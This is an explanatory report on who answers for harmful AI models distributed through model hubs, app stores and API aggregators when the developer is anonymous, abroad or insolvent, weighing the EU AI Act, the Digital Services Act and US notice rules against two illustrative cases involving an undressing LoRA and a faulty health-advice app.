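# Who answers for an AI model when its developer cannot be reached: hubs, app stores and API aggregators

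## How AI models reach users when no developer can be held to account

An AI model is a file of numbers that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question or a photograph, into an output. The model's developer is the person or organisation that made the file. Many users never deal with the developer. They get the model from a model hub, a website where people upload models for others to download, or inside a program from an app store. Others reach it through an API aggregator, a service that sells access to many firms' models through one programming interface (API), the channel by which one program sends requests to another. "Platform" here means any of these intermediaries.

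When a model does harm, a victim or a regulator normally goes after the developer, or after whoever misused the model. Sometimes there is no developer to go after. The uploader gave a false name, or the company has closed, or it sits abroad with no local office or agent, or it has no money. Such a developer is unreachable, and the question is then whether anyone else on the way from developer to user owes the victim anything. Five answers compete:

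- Duties belong to developers and to the businesses that build on their models, and to nobody in between.
- A hub is a host, and should act when someone notifies it of illegal material.
- Platforms should have safety duties of their own.
- Developers should have to identify themselves, and appoint a local representative, before a platform lists their models.
- The platform should answer in the developer's place.

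Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, concluded that neither the laws on online platforms nor the laws on AI adequately covered hubs, which were in practice regulating themselves. They wrote before the EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and legislators have since been filling the gap unevenly.

### Model files, open weights and fine-tunes

A model file contains numbers called weights, or parameters, and large models have billions of them. A developer sets the weights by training, which means adjusting them repeatedly until the model produces the wanted outputs. To use the model, somebody has to load the file into software and run it, usually on graphics processors (GPUs), which are chips suited to this kind of arithmetic. The company that holds a model file is therefore often not the company that runs it.

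OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their flagship models on servers they control, and sell access. If either company withdraws a model, everyone loses access to it. Other developers publish open weights, which anyone can copy, run and alter. Once a copy is on someone else's machine, the developer cannot withdraw it, repair it or see what people do with it.

Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further on new material. The result, called a fine-tune, may behave quite differently from the original. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI, on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's far-right "politically incorrect" board. His model, GPT-4chan, wrote similarly offensive posts.

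A fine-tune can be distributed as a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small add-on file that holds only the changes to the base model. Much of a model consists of large grids of numbers. A grid W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, for example, holds about 16.8 million. Instead of storing a new version of W, the fine-tuner trains two thin grids, B (4,096 by 16) and A (16 by 4,096), and the software uses W + BA. Together, B and A hold about 131,000 numbers, 128 times fewer than W, so a hobbyist can make a LoRA on modest hardware and upload it in seconds. The LoRA is useless without the base model, but the base model's developer usually doesn't know it exists.

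Many accounts on hubs also repackage models that others trained, for instance by storing the weights at lower precision so that the model fits on a laptop. As a result, people often find a model under the name of someone who did not train it. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of Hugging Face's download records from June 2020 to August 2025, describes these repackagers as a new layer between the makers of base models and the people who use them. Among models posted in the last year of the data, one such account, lmstudio-community, received 16.4% of downloads, compared with 9.6% for the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

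### The three routes

A user can download a model from a hub, install an app that uses it, or access it through a hosted demo or an API, with the model running on a computer that a platform or its supplier operates.

| Route | Who holds the file | Who runs the model | Who earns money | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Download from a hub | The hub, and everyone who has downloaded it | The user, on their own or a rented computer | Often nobody, from the download itself; the hub sells other services | The hub or the uploader can delete the listing; nobody can recall the copies |
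| Hosted demo | The hub | The hub's computers, with code that the uploader wrote | Often nobody directly; the hub sells faster hardware | The hub or the uploader, at once |
| API aggregator | A hosting company, or the developer | The same company | The hosting company, and the aggregator through its fee or margin | The aggregator or the hosting company, for its own customers |
| App from a store | The app's maker, a hosting company, or the user's phone | Whichever of them holds it | The app's maker, and the store through its commission | The store for new installations; whoever runs the server for everyone |

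Platforms do least when users download a model. Hugging Face's *The Model Hub* describes a place for storing, finding and sharing models. People who download one must run it on their own computing infrastructure, on site or in the cloud (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) allow the company to remove a user's content at any time at its own discretion. But under the same terms, anyone who makes a repository public gives every other user a perpetual and irrevocable licence to reproduce and distribute its contents. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, still recorded that clause in the May 2026 version. If the uploader closes the account, Hugging Face will try to delete the uploader's repositories within 90 days, but copies that other users made stay up.

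A hosted demo is a web page where visitors can use an uploaded model without installing anything. Hugging Face calls these Spaces. The uploader writes the page and chooses the model, and the hub's hardware runs the model on the text or picture a visitor submits. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, the company can lend a demo a high-end Nvidia GPU only while the demo needs it. Because the hub runs the model as well as storing it, it could inspect the inputs and outputs, and it can shut down the demo for every visitor.

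GPT-4chan shows that a hub can control downloads and browser use of a model separately. Hugging Face offered the model both as a download and in a browser "playground". Gorwa and Veale recount that three days after the upload, the chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the experiment inappropriate but said the model might stay if its developer, Kilcher, added warnings and turned off the playground and one-click deployment. The staff later decided to block access altogether. The company could negotiate with Kilcher because he was a public figure who had posted a video about his stunt.

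An aggregator such as OpenRouter receives requests from customers' programs at one address, passes each request to a company that hosts the model, and bills the customer. Several hosting companies may offer the same open-weights model at different prices, and the developer may have no contract with any of them and earn nothing. An earlier marketplace, Algorithmia, founded in Seattle in 2013, took a fee each time someone queried a model that a third party had uploaded. Aggregators have sometimes listed models from unnamed makers. Hugging Face also sells API access to models on its hub, so one company can be the store, the demo host and the seller of access for the same file.

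Apps involve another party, the integrator, which is a business that builds someone else's model into its own product. Some apps run a small model on the phone, but more often the app sends the user's words to a server, which may belong to the integrator, a hosting company or a supplier behind an aggregator. The user sees the app's name and may never learn which model wrote the answer. Apple or Google can remove the app from its store, and the integrator can switch the service off, but neither action affects the model file.

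### The size and ownership of the hubs

Hugging Face is by far the largest hub. In July 2026 it hosted over 2.9 million models and 1.5 million Spaces, according to *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a study for the non-profit AI Forensics. Hugging Face's documentation now lists "over 3M" models and 2 million Spaces. More than 18 million people and 200,000 companies use the site, according to Nvidia's chief executive in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026).

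Most of these models get little use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* excluded every model with fewer than 200 downloads, which left 851,000 of 1.88 million. Those accounted for 97.6% of all downloads, and 2,875 popular models accounted for almost half. Downloads are a rough measure of use, since one download may serve a million people or none, but they are so concentrated that the conclusion still holds.

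Three French entrepreneurs founded Hugging Face in New York in 2016, according to DW. It is a Delaware corporation, so American courts can easily reach it. On 3 September 2026, Nvidia confirmed that it had agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion. The purchase has not closed. As of 4 December 2026, the two companies still aimed to close it in the first half of 2027, subject to regulators' approval, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). Until then, Hugging Face belongs to its existing shareholders, who include Nvidia's competitors AMD, Intel and Qualcomm, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026).

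The sale of Hugging Face to Nvidia affects who could pay a victim. Hugging Face was earning roughly $150 million a year at the time of the deal, by the estimate of Fortune (2026), while its new owner would be the world's most valuable company. Nvidia would also own a site on which it publishes, since it has released more than 500 models there and describes itself as the largest contributor. The US Justice Department has been asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to a Reuters report summarised in Stan (2026), *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. People worried about harmful models are concerned with the same distribution point, though for different reasons than competition officials.

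Smaller hubs serve particular purposes. Civitai, an American start-up, specialises in image models and LoRAs for them. GitHub, which Microsoft bought in 2018, is a general software site where people also post models. The Chinese company Alibaba runs its own hub, ModelScope, where a takedown order from a European or American regulator would have much less force.

### Four kinds of unreachable developer

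Hugging Face's terms make users solely responsible for what they post and require them to cover the company's costs if someone makes a claim over it. These obligations help only if someone can find the uploader and the uploader can pay. Claims often fail for one of four reasons, and a remedy that works for one may not work for another.

The developer may be anonymous. In June 2019 the technology site Motherboard reported on DeepNude, an app that turned photographs of clothed women into nudes, whose maker gave only the name Alberto. Hubs ask for little more when someone opens an account. Hugging Face's terms require an accurate e-mail address, username and full name, along with a password, but the rules on accounts mention no check. GitHub requires a valid e-mail address and a human account holder. A victim needs the developer's name, and only the platform can supply it, either by checking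 identity before it lists a model or by handing over its records afterwards under a court order.

Anonymous developers are hard to count. In the Hugging Face download records, 33.8% of downloads of newly posted models between August 2024 and August 2025 went to models from users with no affiliation, and another 23.8% to models from international or online groups with no single home country. Many of these people publish under their real names, so the figures are best read as a rough upper limit on the share of downloads that went to anonymous developers' models, and well above the share for developers who would be impossible to trace.

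A developer may have dissolved or stopped supporting its model. Runway removed the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its Hugging Face page in August 2024, but other people's copies remained in wide use. Runway still exists, whereas a start-up that goes bankrupt leaves nobody to contact. Checking a developer's identity at upload does not help victims once the company has dissolved, because the name leads only to an entry in a register of closed firms. The remaining options are to act on the model file through whoever now distributes it, or to draw on insurance or a compensation fund arranged while the firm still existed.

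The developer may be abroad and have no local representative. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority questioned DeepSeek about its chatbot, and the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority then ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. DeepSeek's app disappeared from the Italian app stores that week, but anyone in Italy could still download its open weights from Hugging Face. The authority knew who DeepSeek was without an identity check, but it had no person or firm in Europe that it could address and, if necessary, fine. A duty to appoint a local representative would fill that gap.

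The last kind is a developer that can be identified but cannot be made to pay, which lawyers call judgment-proof. Clearview AI, an American face-recognition company, has known officers and a known address. The Dutch data protection authority fined it €30.5 million in September 2024, and the company called the decision unenforceable. In the United States, the settlement of a privacy suit, which a judge approved in 2025, gave the claimants a stake in the company's value because the company could not fund a large cash payment. More information about such a developer does not help the victim, nor does a representative who only receives letters. Either somebody else has to pay, or the developer has to put up money or insurance in advance.

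The kinds of unreachable developer overlap. An anonymous uploader may also live abroad and own nothing, in which case a rule that forces disclosure of their name still leaves the victim with no practical way to get compensation.

### Two cases

Two invented cases serve to test the five answers.

In Case A, an account under a made-up name uploads a LoRA to a hub. When added to a popular open image model, the LoRA makes the model undress people in photographs. Anyone can download it, and the same account has set up a demo on the hub's own machines that turns photographs that visitors submit into nudes. The company that made the image model is well known but had no part in making the LoRA. A woman whose classmates have shared such a picture of her wants the tool stopped and wants someone to compensate her.

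Bouchaud and Semenzin found real counterparts of Case A on Hugging Face, including models made to undress people in pictures and free demos that do it in a browser. The resulting images are generally called non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). They also gave each of the models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces a picture of an AI-generated person and a one-line request to make the person topless. Seven of the nine models produced the requested image.

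To see what visitors ask for, the researchers put up their own image-editing Spaces, which logged requests and returned only an error message. They collected 1,081 distinct requests over a week. A language model sorted these, and people checked a sample. It classed 73% as sexual, and 83% of those sought to undress or sexualise a person in the submitted picture. Such requests made up about six in ten of the total, although the Spaces were not advertised as undressing tools. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can tell how many of the pictures showed real people.

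*Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, took the findings to the European Commission, the French police's reporting portal Pharos and the media regulator Arcom. In Australia, the eSafety Commissioner's *Hugging Face* page warns of reports that users upload models that can make non-consensual material. It also notes that the company says it removes models that break its rules.

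Case A is the simple version of this problem for a hub because its LoRA has one purpose, whereas the seven models that complied were general editing tools. Hugging Face's policy forbids non-consensual sexual content, and an EU ban on AI systems designed to make it took effect on 2 December 2026. Hardly anyone would defend keeping the file up. The dispute is over who has to look for it, how fast they must act, and who compensates the woman in the picture.

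In Case B, a company abroad publishes a capable language model with open weights, under its own name. It has no office or representative in the country where the harm occurs. Several hubs offer the weights, some in repackaged versions. An aggregator sells access to the model through hosting companies, and a small local firm uses it to build a health-advice app, which it sells through the app stores. The app gives a man wrong advice about a medicine and he ends up in hospital. The health regulator writes to the developer for its safety tests and gets no reply.

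Models from Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads of newly posted models on Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, so the supply chain in Case B is ordinary, whatever share of those developers have a representative in Europe or America. Most people who use such a model do nothing wrong with it, and they would all lose it if a hub deleted it. The man in hospital has more people to turn to than the woman in Case A. The integrator is local and sold him the app, and the aggregator, the hosting company and the store all took money along the way. But none of them trained the model or has seen the developer's tests. He could still sue the developer in its own country, in a foreign language and at his own expense, but that is seldom worth trying for one injured customer.

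## The view that duties belong to developers and to those who build on their models

On this view, the developer answers for the model, the integrator answers for the product it builds with the model, and a platform has no duties merely because it distributes the file.

The strongest argument for this view is that developers and integrators know more about a model's risks than a hub does. Developers choose the training data and run the tests, so they know, or could find out, where a model fails. Integrators decide what the model is for. The same language model can write limericks in one app and give dosage advice in another, and only the maker of the second app knows that patients will act on the answers. That company can test the model on questions about medicines, block the subjects it handles badly, have a pharmacist review the replies or choose another model. The staff of a hub with some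 three million models trained hardly any of them, and they rarely learn what people do with a model after downloading it.

Defenders of the view also worry that a hub held liable would have good reason to delete any model that looked risky, since it earns little or nothing from any single file. People who used those models harmlessly would lose them. An integrator earns revenue that can offset the risk, and it can usually make its product safer without withdrawing it.

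Supporters of this view also argue that an integrator is responsible for its product whether or not the model's developer replies, so a careful company will prefer a model whose developer does. They say this gives developers who want business customers a reason to be reachable, and nobody needs to police the hubs. The argument works only if there is an integrator and it can learn enough about a stranger's model for the responsibility to be fair.

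### Who counts as a provider

The EU's AI Act follows this view. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) counts six main categories of actor in the Act, and a website that stores other people's models is not one of them.

The Act includes importers and distributors, the middlemen of ordinary product law. But Article 3, in the European Commission's online edition, limits both terms to AI systems, meaning working products such as a chatbot or an app, and leaves out AI models, the files inside those products. A hub that passes on a model file is therefore neither an importer nor a distributor. An app store may well be a distributor of the AI apps it sells, but distributors' duties belong to the Act's rules on high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed those rules to December 2027 for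 some systems and August 2028 for others.

For models, the duties fall on the provider. Article 3 defines the provider as whoever creates a general-purpose AI model, or commissions one, and places it on the market under its own name or brand, even if it charges nothing. A general-purpose model can do a wide range of tasks, and others can build it into many products. As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text.

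The provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to integrators, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce large-scale dangers. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is in this class.

"Placing on the market" means making a model available in the EU for the first time. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give examples, including a first upload to a public hub, a first offer through an API, and inclusion in a mobile app that reaches Europeans through an app store. The guidelines also cover developers outside the EU. If actor A develops a model and uploads it to an online repository hosted by actor C, the guidelines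 treat A as the provider and assign C no role.

Only the first supply of a model counts, so an aggregator that later resells access to weights already on a hub is not a provider. Neither is a repackager such as lmstudio-community, because storing weights at lower precision involves almost no training.

The definition does not fit well when an aggregator lists a model from an unnamed maker. The maker has not used its own name, and the aggregator neither developed the model nor commissioned it, so on a literal reading of the Act, the model may have no provider.

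The guidelines are not legally binding, but in practice they bind the Commission, which will base its enforcement on them. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines also do not cover liability law, so A's status as provider does not decide whether a victim could sue C for damages in a national court.

### Free uploads and commercial activity

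Under Article 3, supplying a model counts as making it available on the market only if it happens "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not the supplier charges for it. Someone who uploads a model for free can therefore be a provider, but should not count as one if the upload is non-commercial.

A company like the developer in Case B is clearly engaged in commerce when it releases a model for free, because firms give models away to win customers, staff and reputation. The Act supports treating a free release as placing a model on the market. It exempts free and open-source models from some of the duties of providers, and that exemption would be pointless if a free release never counted.

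Amateurs are harder to classify. The guidelines say that "commercial activity" should be interpreted in line with the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product law, which considers how regularly someone supplies a product and with what intention. It normally excludes occasional supplies by hobbyists. Recital 103, in the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that offering an AI component through an open repository is not in itself a way of monetising it. The recital concerns the open-source exemption, not the meaning of commercial activity, but it would be odd to treat the same upload as unmonetised under the exemption and yet as commercial.

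A person who uploads one LoRA under a made-up name is probably not a provider, but someone who uploads hundreds and sells early access to new ones probably is. To tell them apart, an authority needs evidence about the uploader's business, which is hard to collect when it cannot identify the uploader.

### The authorised representative

A provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative inside it, by written mandate, before placing a model on the EU market (Article 54 of the AI Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's online guide). The representative checks that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and met its other duties, and keeps a copy of that documentation and the provider's contact details for ten years after the model's release. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models, can demand documents and cooperation from the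 representative instead of the provider.

The representative is little more than a contact point for officials. Nothing in Article 54 makes it pay the provider's fines or a victim's damages. It must end the mandate, and tell the AI Office why, if it has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act. This warns the office but leaves it without a local contact just as a dispute begins.

Many providers do not need a representative. Article 54 exempts models under a free and open-source licence if the developer has published the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, unless the model poses systemic risk. The Commission reads these conditions strictly. Research-only licences do not qualify, nor do licences that require companies to seek a separate licence once they have a certain number of users. Proportionate safety restrictions and optional paid support are acceptable.

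Suppose that the developer in Case B used 10^24 operations to train its model, well below the threshold for systemic risk. Under a fully open licence, it does not have to appoint a representative, keep its test results on file for the authorities or give integrators any documentation. If it adds a clause requiring very large companies to buy a licence, it must do all three, even though the clause makes no difference to the man in hospital.

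The Commission justifies the exemptions on the grounds that open models contribute to research and innovation and that publishing the weights makes them transparent. Transparency is a fair reason to waive some paperwork, since outsiders can examine the model themselves, but a poor reason to waive the requirement for a representative, since a regulator cannot learn from the weights whom to contact. Cost is a better justification, because a university laboratory that gives a model away may not have the money to retain a firm in Brussels for ten years and might block European users instead.

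### When the duty moves downstream

Sometimes the duties of a model's provider pass to a company further along the chain.

The guidelines cover a developer that supplies a model outside the EU to an integrator that sells a product containing it inside the EU. Normally the developer is still the model's provider, but if it has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", the integrator becomes the provider. Tencent, for example, released its video model HunyuanVideo in December 2024 under a licence that did not apply in the EU, Britain or South Korea. The guidelines leave unclear whether a line in a licence is enough when anyone in Europe can still download the file.

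An integrator in this position takes on duties it can hardly fulfil, because it would have to document a training process it never saw and summarise data it never had. The open-source exemption would probably not help, because a licence that bars a whole continent does not let everyone use the model. In practice the rule discourages European companies from using such models, which is consistent with the view that integrators should choose their suppliers carefully.

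The other rule concerns people who modify a model. The Act itself does not settle who is responsible after a modification, as the law firm Orrick noted in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). The Commission treats a modifier as a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator of such a change is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

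If a model took 10^24 operations to train, the threshold for a fine-tune is a third of that, or about 3.3 × 10^23. A fine-tune that took 10^21 operations used 0.1% of the original computation and would have to be about 330 times larger to reach the threshold. Developers do not always publish a model's training computation, so the guidelines provide substitute figures for modifiers who neither know it nor can estimate it.

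| Original model | Threshold for the modifier | Fine-tune of 10^21 as a share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations, figure known | 3.3 × 10^23 | 0.3% |
| Figure unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^22 | 3% |
| Figure unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 | 0.03% |

A GPU that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need about a month for this fine-tune and about 26 years to reach the first threshold. Many hobbyists' LoRAs take hours. No fine-tune of this size can meet the criterion, whatever the original model. If 10^21 operations were more than a third of the original's training, the original would have taken fewer than 3 × 10^21, far below the 10^23 that marks a general-purpose model.

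The European Commission concedes that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and calls it forward-looking. In its questions and answers for developers, it presents the high threshold as a benefit because the vast majority of developers can build on existing models without excessive burden.

Computation is a reasonable measure of how much new training someone has done, and a lot of training usually means a lot of new data, which matters for documentation and copyright. But computation is a bad measure of harm. A few hundred pictures and an evening's training can give an image model a single abusive purpose, and removing a language model's safety training can also take little computation. Since the one-third threshold is only an indicator, the Commission could argue that a small fine-tune had changed a model's capabilities significantly. That would help a victim very little, because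 a modifier who becomes a provider must supply documentation, a copyright policy and a data summary for the modification alone, and appoint a representative if based abroad. The modifier has duties to reduce danger only if the original model posed systemic risk.

### Enforcement when the developer does not reply

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties of model providers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information, evaluate a model, and request under Article 93 that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall it. Under Article 101, a provider that ignores any of these requests risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

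The European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 (2026) added an urgent procedure that lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage, for example to health, and the evidence points to an infringement. These measures include stopping a provider from making a model available.

In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission describes technical dialogues with providers as its first tool, with formal powers in reserve. This approach suits companies such as OpenAI and Google, which have European customers and offices. Christoph, a technology governance researcher at Harvard, argues in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026) that the AI Office has too few staff even for its work with such companies. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended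 at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. An understaffed office has little reason to spend months on a developer who never answers.

Suppose the Commission asks the developer in Case B for the safety tests and gets no reply. It sends its preliminary findings and must allow at least 21 days for a response. It can then impose a fine, up to five years after the conduct, and has five years to collect once the fine is final. If the company has no assets in the EU, collection depends on the courts of its home country. The implementing regulation contains no procedure for an addressee whom the Commission cannot find.

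An order to withdraw the model is no more effective. The Commission can address it only to the provider, and the listing stays up until the provider or the hub deletes it. Even a developer that complied could remove only its own listing, not the repackaged versions or the copies on users' machines. The hub's staff might take the model down under the hub's own terms in response to the decision, but the rules on models give the Commission no power to make them do so.

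Even if the developer does not respond, the Commission can download an open-weight model and test it, which could replace at least some of the missing evidence. Others can also prompt the Commission to act. National market surveillance authorities may ask it to use its powers, as the Future of Life Institute explains in its overview of enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), integrators have their own channel for complaining about the providers of the models they use.

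Authorities have more power over an AI system, such as an app, than over a model. Under the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation, a national authority can require the removal of content from a website if nothing else will end a serious risk. If that fails, it can require internet intermediaries to restrict access. The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office the same powers over certain AI systems, chiefly those whose maker also made the underlying model. A demo hosted on a hub is arguably an AI system, so an authority could use these powers against it even when it has no equivalent power over the downloadable file beside it.

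### Free software under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU has already had to decide who is responsible for free components written by volunteers, because most commercial software contains them. Its Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 sets security requirements for software and connected devices, and most of its duties are due to apply from December 2027. For AI models the Act is mainly a comparison, because it covers only cybersecurity and lawyers could dispute whether a file of weights counts as software under it.

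The Cyber Resilience Act treats repositories much as the AI Act's guidelines do. Hosting software on an open repository does not in itself count as making it available on the market, and the operator is a distributor only if it supplies the software as part of a commercial activity. The Cyber Resilience Act is clearer than the AI Act about unpaid authors, because free and open-source software that its makers do not monetise falls outside its definition of commercial activity.

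It also includes a role that the AI Act lacks, the open-source software steward. A steward is an organisation, typically a foundation, that gives sustained support to free software meant for commercial use. It must have a cybersecurity policy and cooperate with the authorities, but they cannot fine it for breaches. This gives regulators a contact without driving away unpaid maintainers. An AI equivalent might suit a research group that maintains a popular open model, but it would not address uploaders who use made-up names.

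Most of the duties fall on manufacturers, who correspond to integrators. They must exercise due diligence over every component they build in, including free ones, and tell the maintainer when they find a vulnerability. They must also deal with the vulnerability in their own product, even if the maintainer can no longer be reached. The AI Act has no general equivalent of these duties for models. It entitles integrators to documentation from the provider of a general-purpose model, but the open-source exemption removes that entitlement for many models. For other free components, Recital 89 advises against imposing duties towards integrators and only encourages developers to document their work.

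A due-diligence duty would be harder to meet for a model than for ordinary software, because nobody can pick out a wrong number among billions of weights the way a programmer can find and rewrite a faulty line of code. An integrator can still test the model for its own use, filter its answers, train it further, or decline a model that has no maintainer. Under this view, integrators should take these precautions anyway.

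### The two cases

In Case B the view works fairly well. The firm that made the health-advice app is local, sold the product and chose the model, and the developer's silence does not excuse it. The injured man therefore has someone to sue, and the regulator has someone to question. If the firm refuses to cooperate, the national authority can go to the app store.

The firm may still be a poor target, because it is small and one serious claim could bankrupt it. It probably has no access to the developer's tests, which an exempt developer need not have kept. If the app counts as a medical device, the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems will not apply before August 2028, although the existing law on medical devices already applies. An action against one app does not affect others that use the same weights. Each integrator has to discover the fault for itself, unless a regulator or the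 hub tells it.

Case A has no integrator. The image model's developer is a provider, but it had nothing to do with the LoRA. The uploader's fine-tune took far less than a third of the computation used to train the original model, and the upload may not be a commercial activity. Some undressing tools may not use a general-purpose model at all. They blank out the clothes in a photograph and have a model fill the gap, and the Commission gives a model trained only to fill in missing parts of images as an example of one that is not general-purpose. The EU's ban on nudification tools applies to providers and deployers of AI systems, but the Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone using a system for personal, non-professional purposes, so the ban does not cover the woman's classmates.

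Defenders of the view reply that other law reaches the classmates, who made and shared the picture, are probably easy to identify, and are most to blame. The Digital Omnibus leaves criminal prosecution open. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states, by June 2027, to criminalise producing and publishing sexually explicit fakes of a person without consent where this is likely to cause serious harm. The woman may also have claims under privacy and data protection law. A hub's lawyer could fairly add that nobody expects the maker of a photo editor to pay for every forged picture made with it.

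Misuse law assigns blame well but does not fully help the woman. The directive covers material made accessible to the public, and whether a class group chat qualifies may depend on national law and the size of the group. The classmates may be teenagers with no money, and many victims never find out who made the picture. Prosecuting everyone who uses an undressing demo would require identifying each of them from records that only the hub might hold. Misuse law also does not help the man in Case B, since neither he nor the app's other users misused anything.

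Even a conviction would leave the LoRA available and the demo running. The uploader could delete both, but nobody knows who that is, so any request to remove them has to go to the hub.

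## The view that a hub is a host and should act when notified

On this view, a model hub that gets such a request is a host, like web hosts, video sites and online marketplaces, which also store what strangers upload. Since the late 1990s, many laws have excused these hosts from searching for illegal material, provided that they deal with it once they know about it. Under the EU's version, called notice and action, anyone may report material to a host, and the host must assess the report and remove what is illegal.

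Part of the case for this view is that hubs receive too many models to check each one thoroughly. Hugging Face had just over 300,000 model repositories in August 2023, according to Gorwa and Veale, and 2.9 million in July 2026, a gain of about 2,400 a day. Checking each new one for 15 minutes would take about a hundred full-time staff, which the company could probably afford. But in 15 minutes a reviewer can only read the description and try a few prompts, and an uploader with something to hide will have written a harmless description.

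Checks before publication also burden people who have done nothing wrong. A student with a translation model for a language with few speakers would wait in the same queue as the maker of a tool for making fake nudes, and a cautious hub might turn the student away. The US Supreme Court reasoned this way about bookshops in *Smith v. California* (1959). Los Angeles had made it a crime to stock an obscene book, whether or not the bookseller knew what was in it. The court struck the rule down because it would lead booksellers to stock only books they had inspected, and the public would lose lawful books along with the obscene ones.

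It seems fair to start blaming a host once it knows about a file, because a company that keeps offering a file after reading a complaint has made a decision that a company unaware of the file has not. The rule also works when the developer is unreachable, because the complaint goes to the hub. EU law requires hosts outside the EU to appoint a legal representative inside it, so a European victim should always have someone to write to.

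Hugging Face's own position is close to this view but gives the company more freedom. Its terms already let it remove anything it chooses, and under a content policy dating from June 2023, its staff weigh a model's origin, how its developers handle it and how people have used it. *Even After an AI Cyberattack* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Delangue, the chief executive, argued in September 2026 that existing cyber laws were probably sufficient to govern AI. He was talking about cyberattacks, which raise different problems from undressing tools, but he also prefers laws that punish misuse to new duties for those who distribute models.

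### How a notice works under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 (DSA) applies to companies that store information for their users. Under Article 6, a host is not liable for illegal material that a user uploaded if the host does not know about it. When someone claims damages, the host must also have been unaware of facts that made the illegality apparent. Once it knows, it keeps its protection only if it acts "expeditiously" to remove the material or block access. The Act sets no deadline in hours. Article 8 rules out any general duty to monitor, and under Article 7 a host does not lose its protection merely because it voluntarily searches for illegal material.

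Articles 16 and 17 set out the procedure:

1. A person or organisation sends the hub a notice that gives the exact web address, explains why the material is illegal and states that the complaint is made in good faith. The sender must normally give a name and e-mail address, except in cases of child sexual abuse.
2. The hub confirms receipt, makes a decision "in a timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner", and tells the sender what it decided and how to contest it.
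3. If it removes or restricts the material, it sends the uploader a statement of reasons, naming the law or the clause of its terms that it relied on. It need not do so if it has no electronic contact details for the uploader.

A notice gives the hub knowledge of illegal material only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A hub that wrongly rejects a clear notice loses the protection of Article 6, but the victim can hold it liable only under some other law, usually a national one. Separately, regulators can fine a hub up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for neglecting the notice procedure.

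Courts and authorities can order a hub to remove material if national or EU law gives them that power. Article 9 sets the form of the order and requires the hub to report what it did in response. Article 9 does not create the power to order removal, so an authority that lacks it has to send an ordinary notice.

Hosts that spread material to the public, as Hugging Face and Civitai do, count as online platforms and have further duties. They must let uploaders and complainants challenge a decision for at least six months, give priority to notices from officially recognised "trusted flaggers", and suspend users who frequently upload manifestly illegal material. Firms with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover of no more than €10 million are exempt from these duties, but not from Articles 16 and 17.

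The heaviest duties, such as yearly assessments of the risks a service poses, start at 45 million monthly users in the EU. Gorwa and Veale argue that hubs tend to escape these duties because a model affects the public through far fewer developers. GitHub reported 11 to 12 million monthly EU users in 2023. Even Hugging Face's worldwide total of roughly 18 million users is below the threshold, although the law also counts visitors without accounts.

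### The American rules

The United States has no general equivalent of the DSA, and a hub's duties after a complaint depend on whether the complaint concerns copyright, a sexual image or something else.

For copyright, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 works much like Article 16. The owner sends a notice to the hub's registered agent, the hub promptly removes the file and tells the uploader, and the uploader may send a counter-notice. The hub then restores the file after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner has gone to court. In the counter-notice, the uploader must give their name and address and consent to the jurisdiction of an American federal court. As Gorwa and Veale point out, people who have stayed anonymous may not want to expose themselves to a lawsuit. If the uploader is anonymous or has vanished, the file therefore usually stays down, even if the complaint was wrong.

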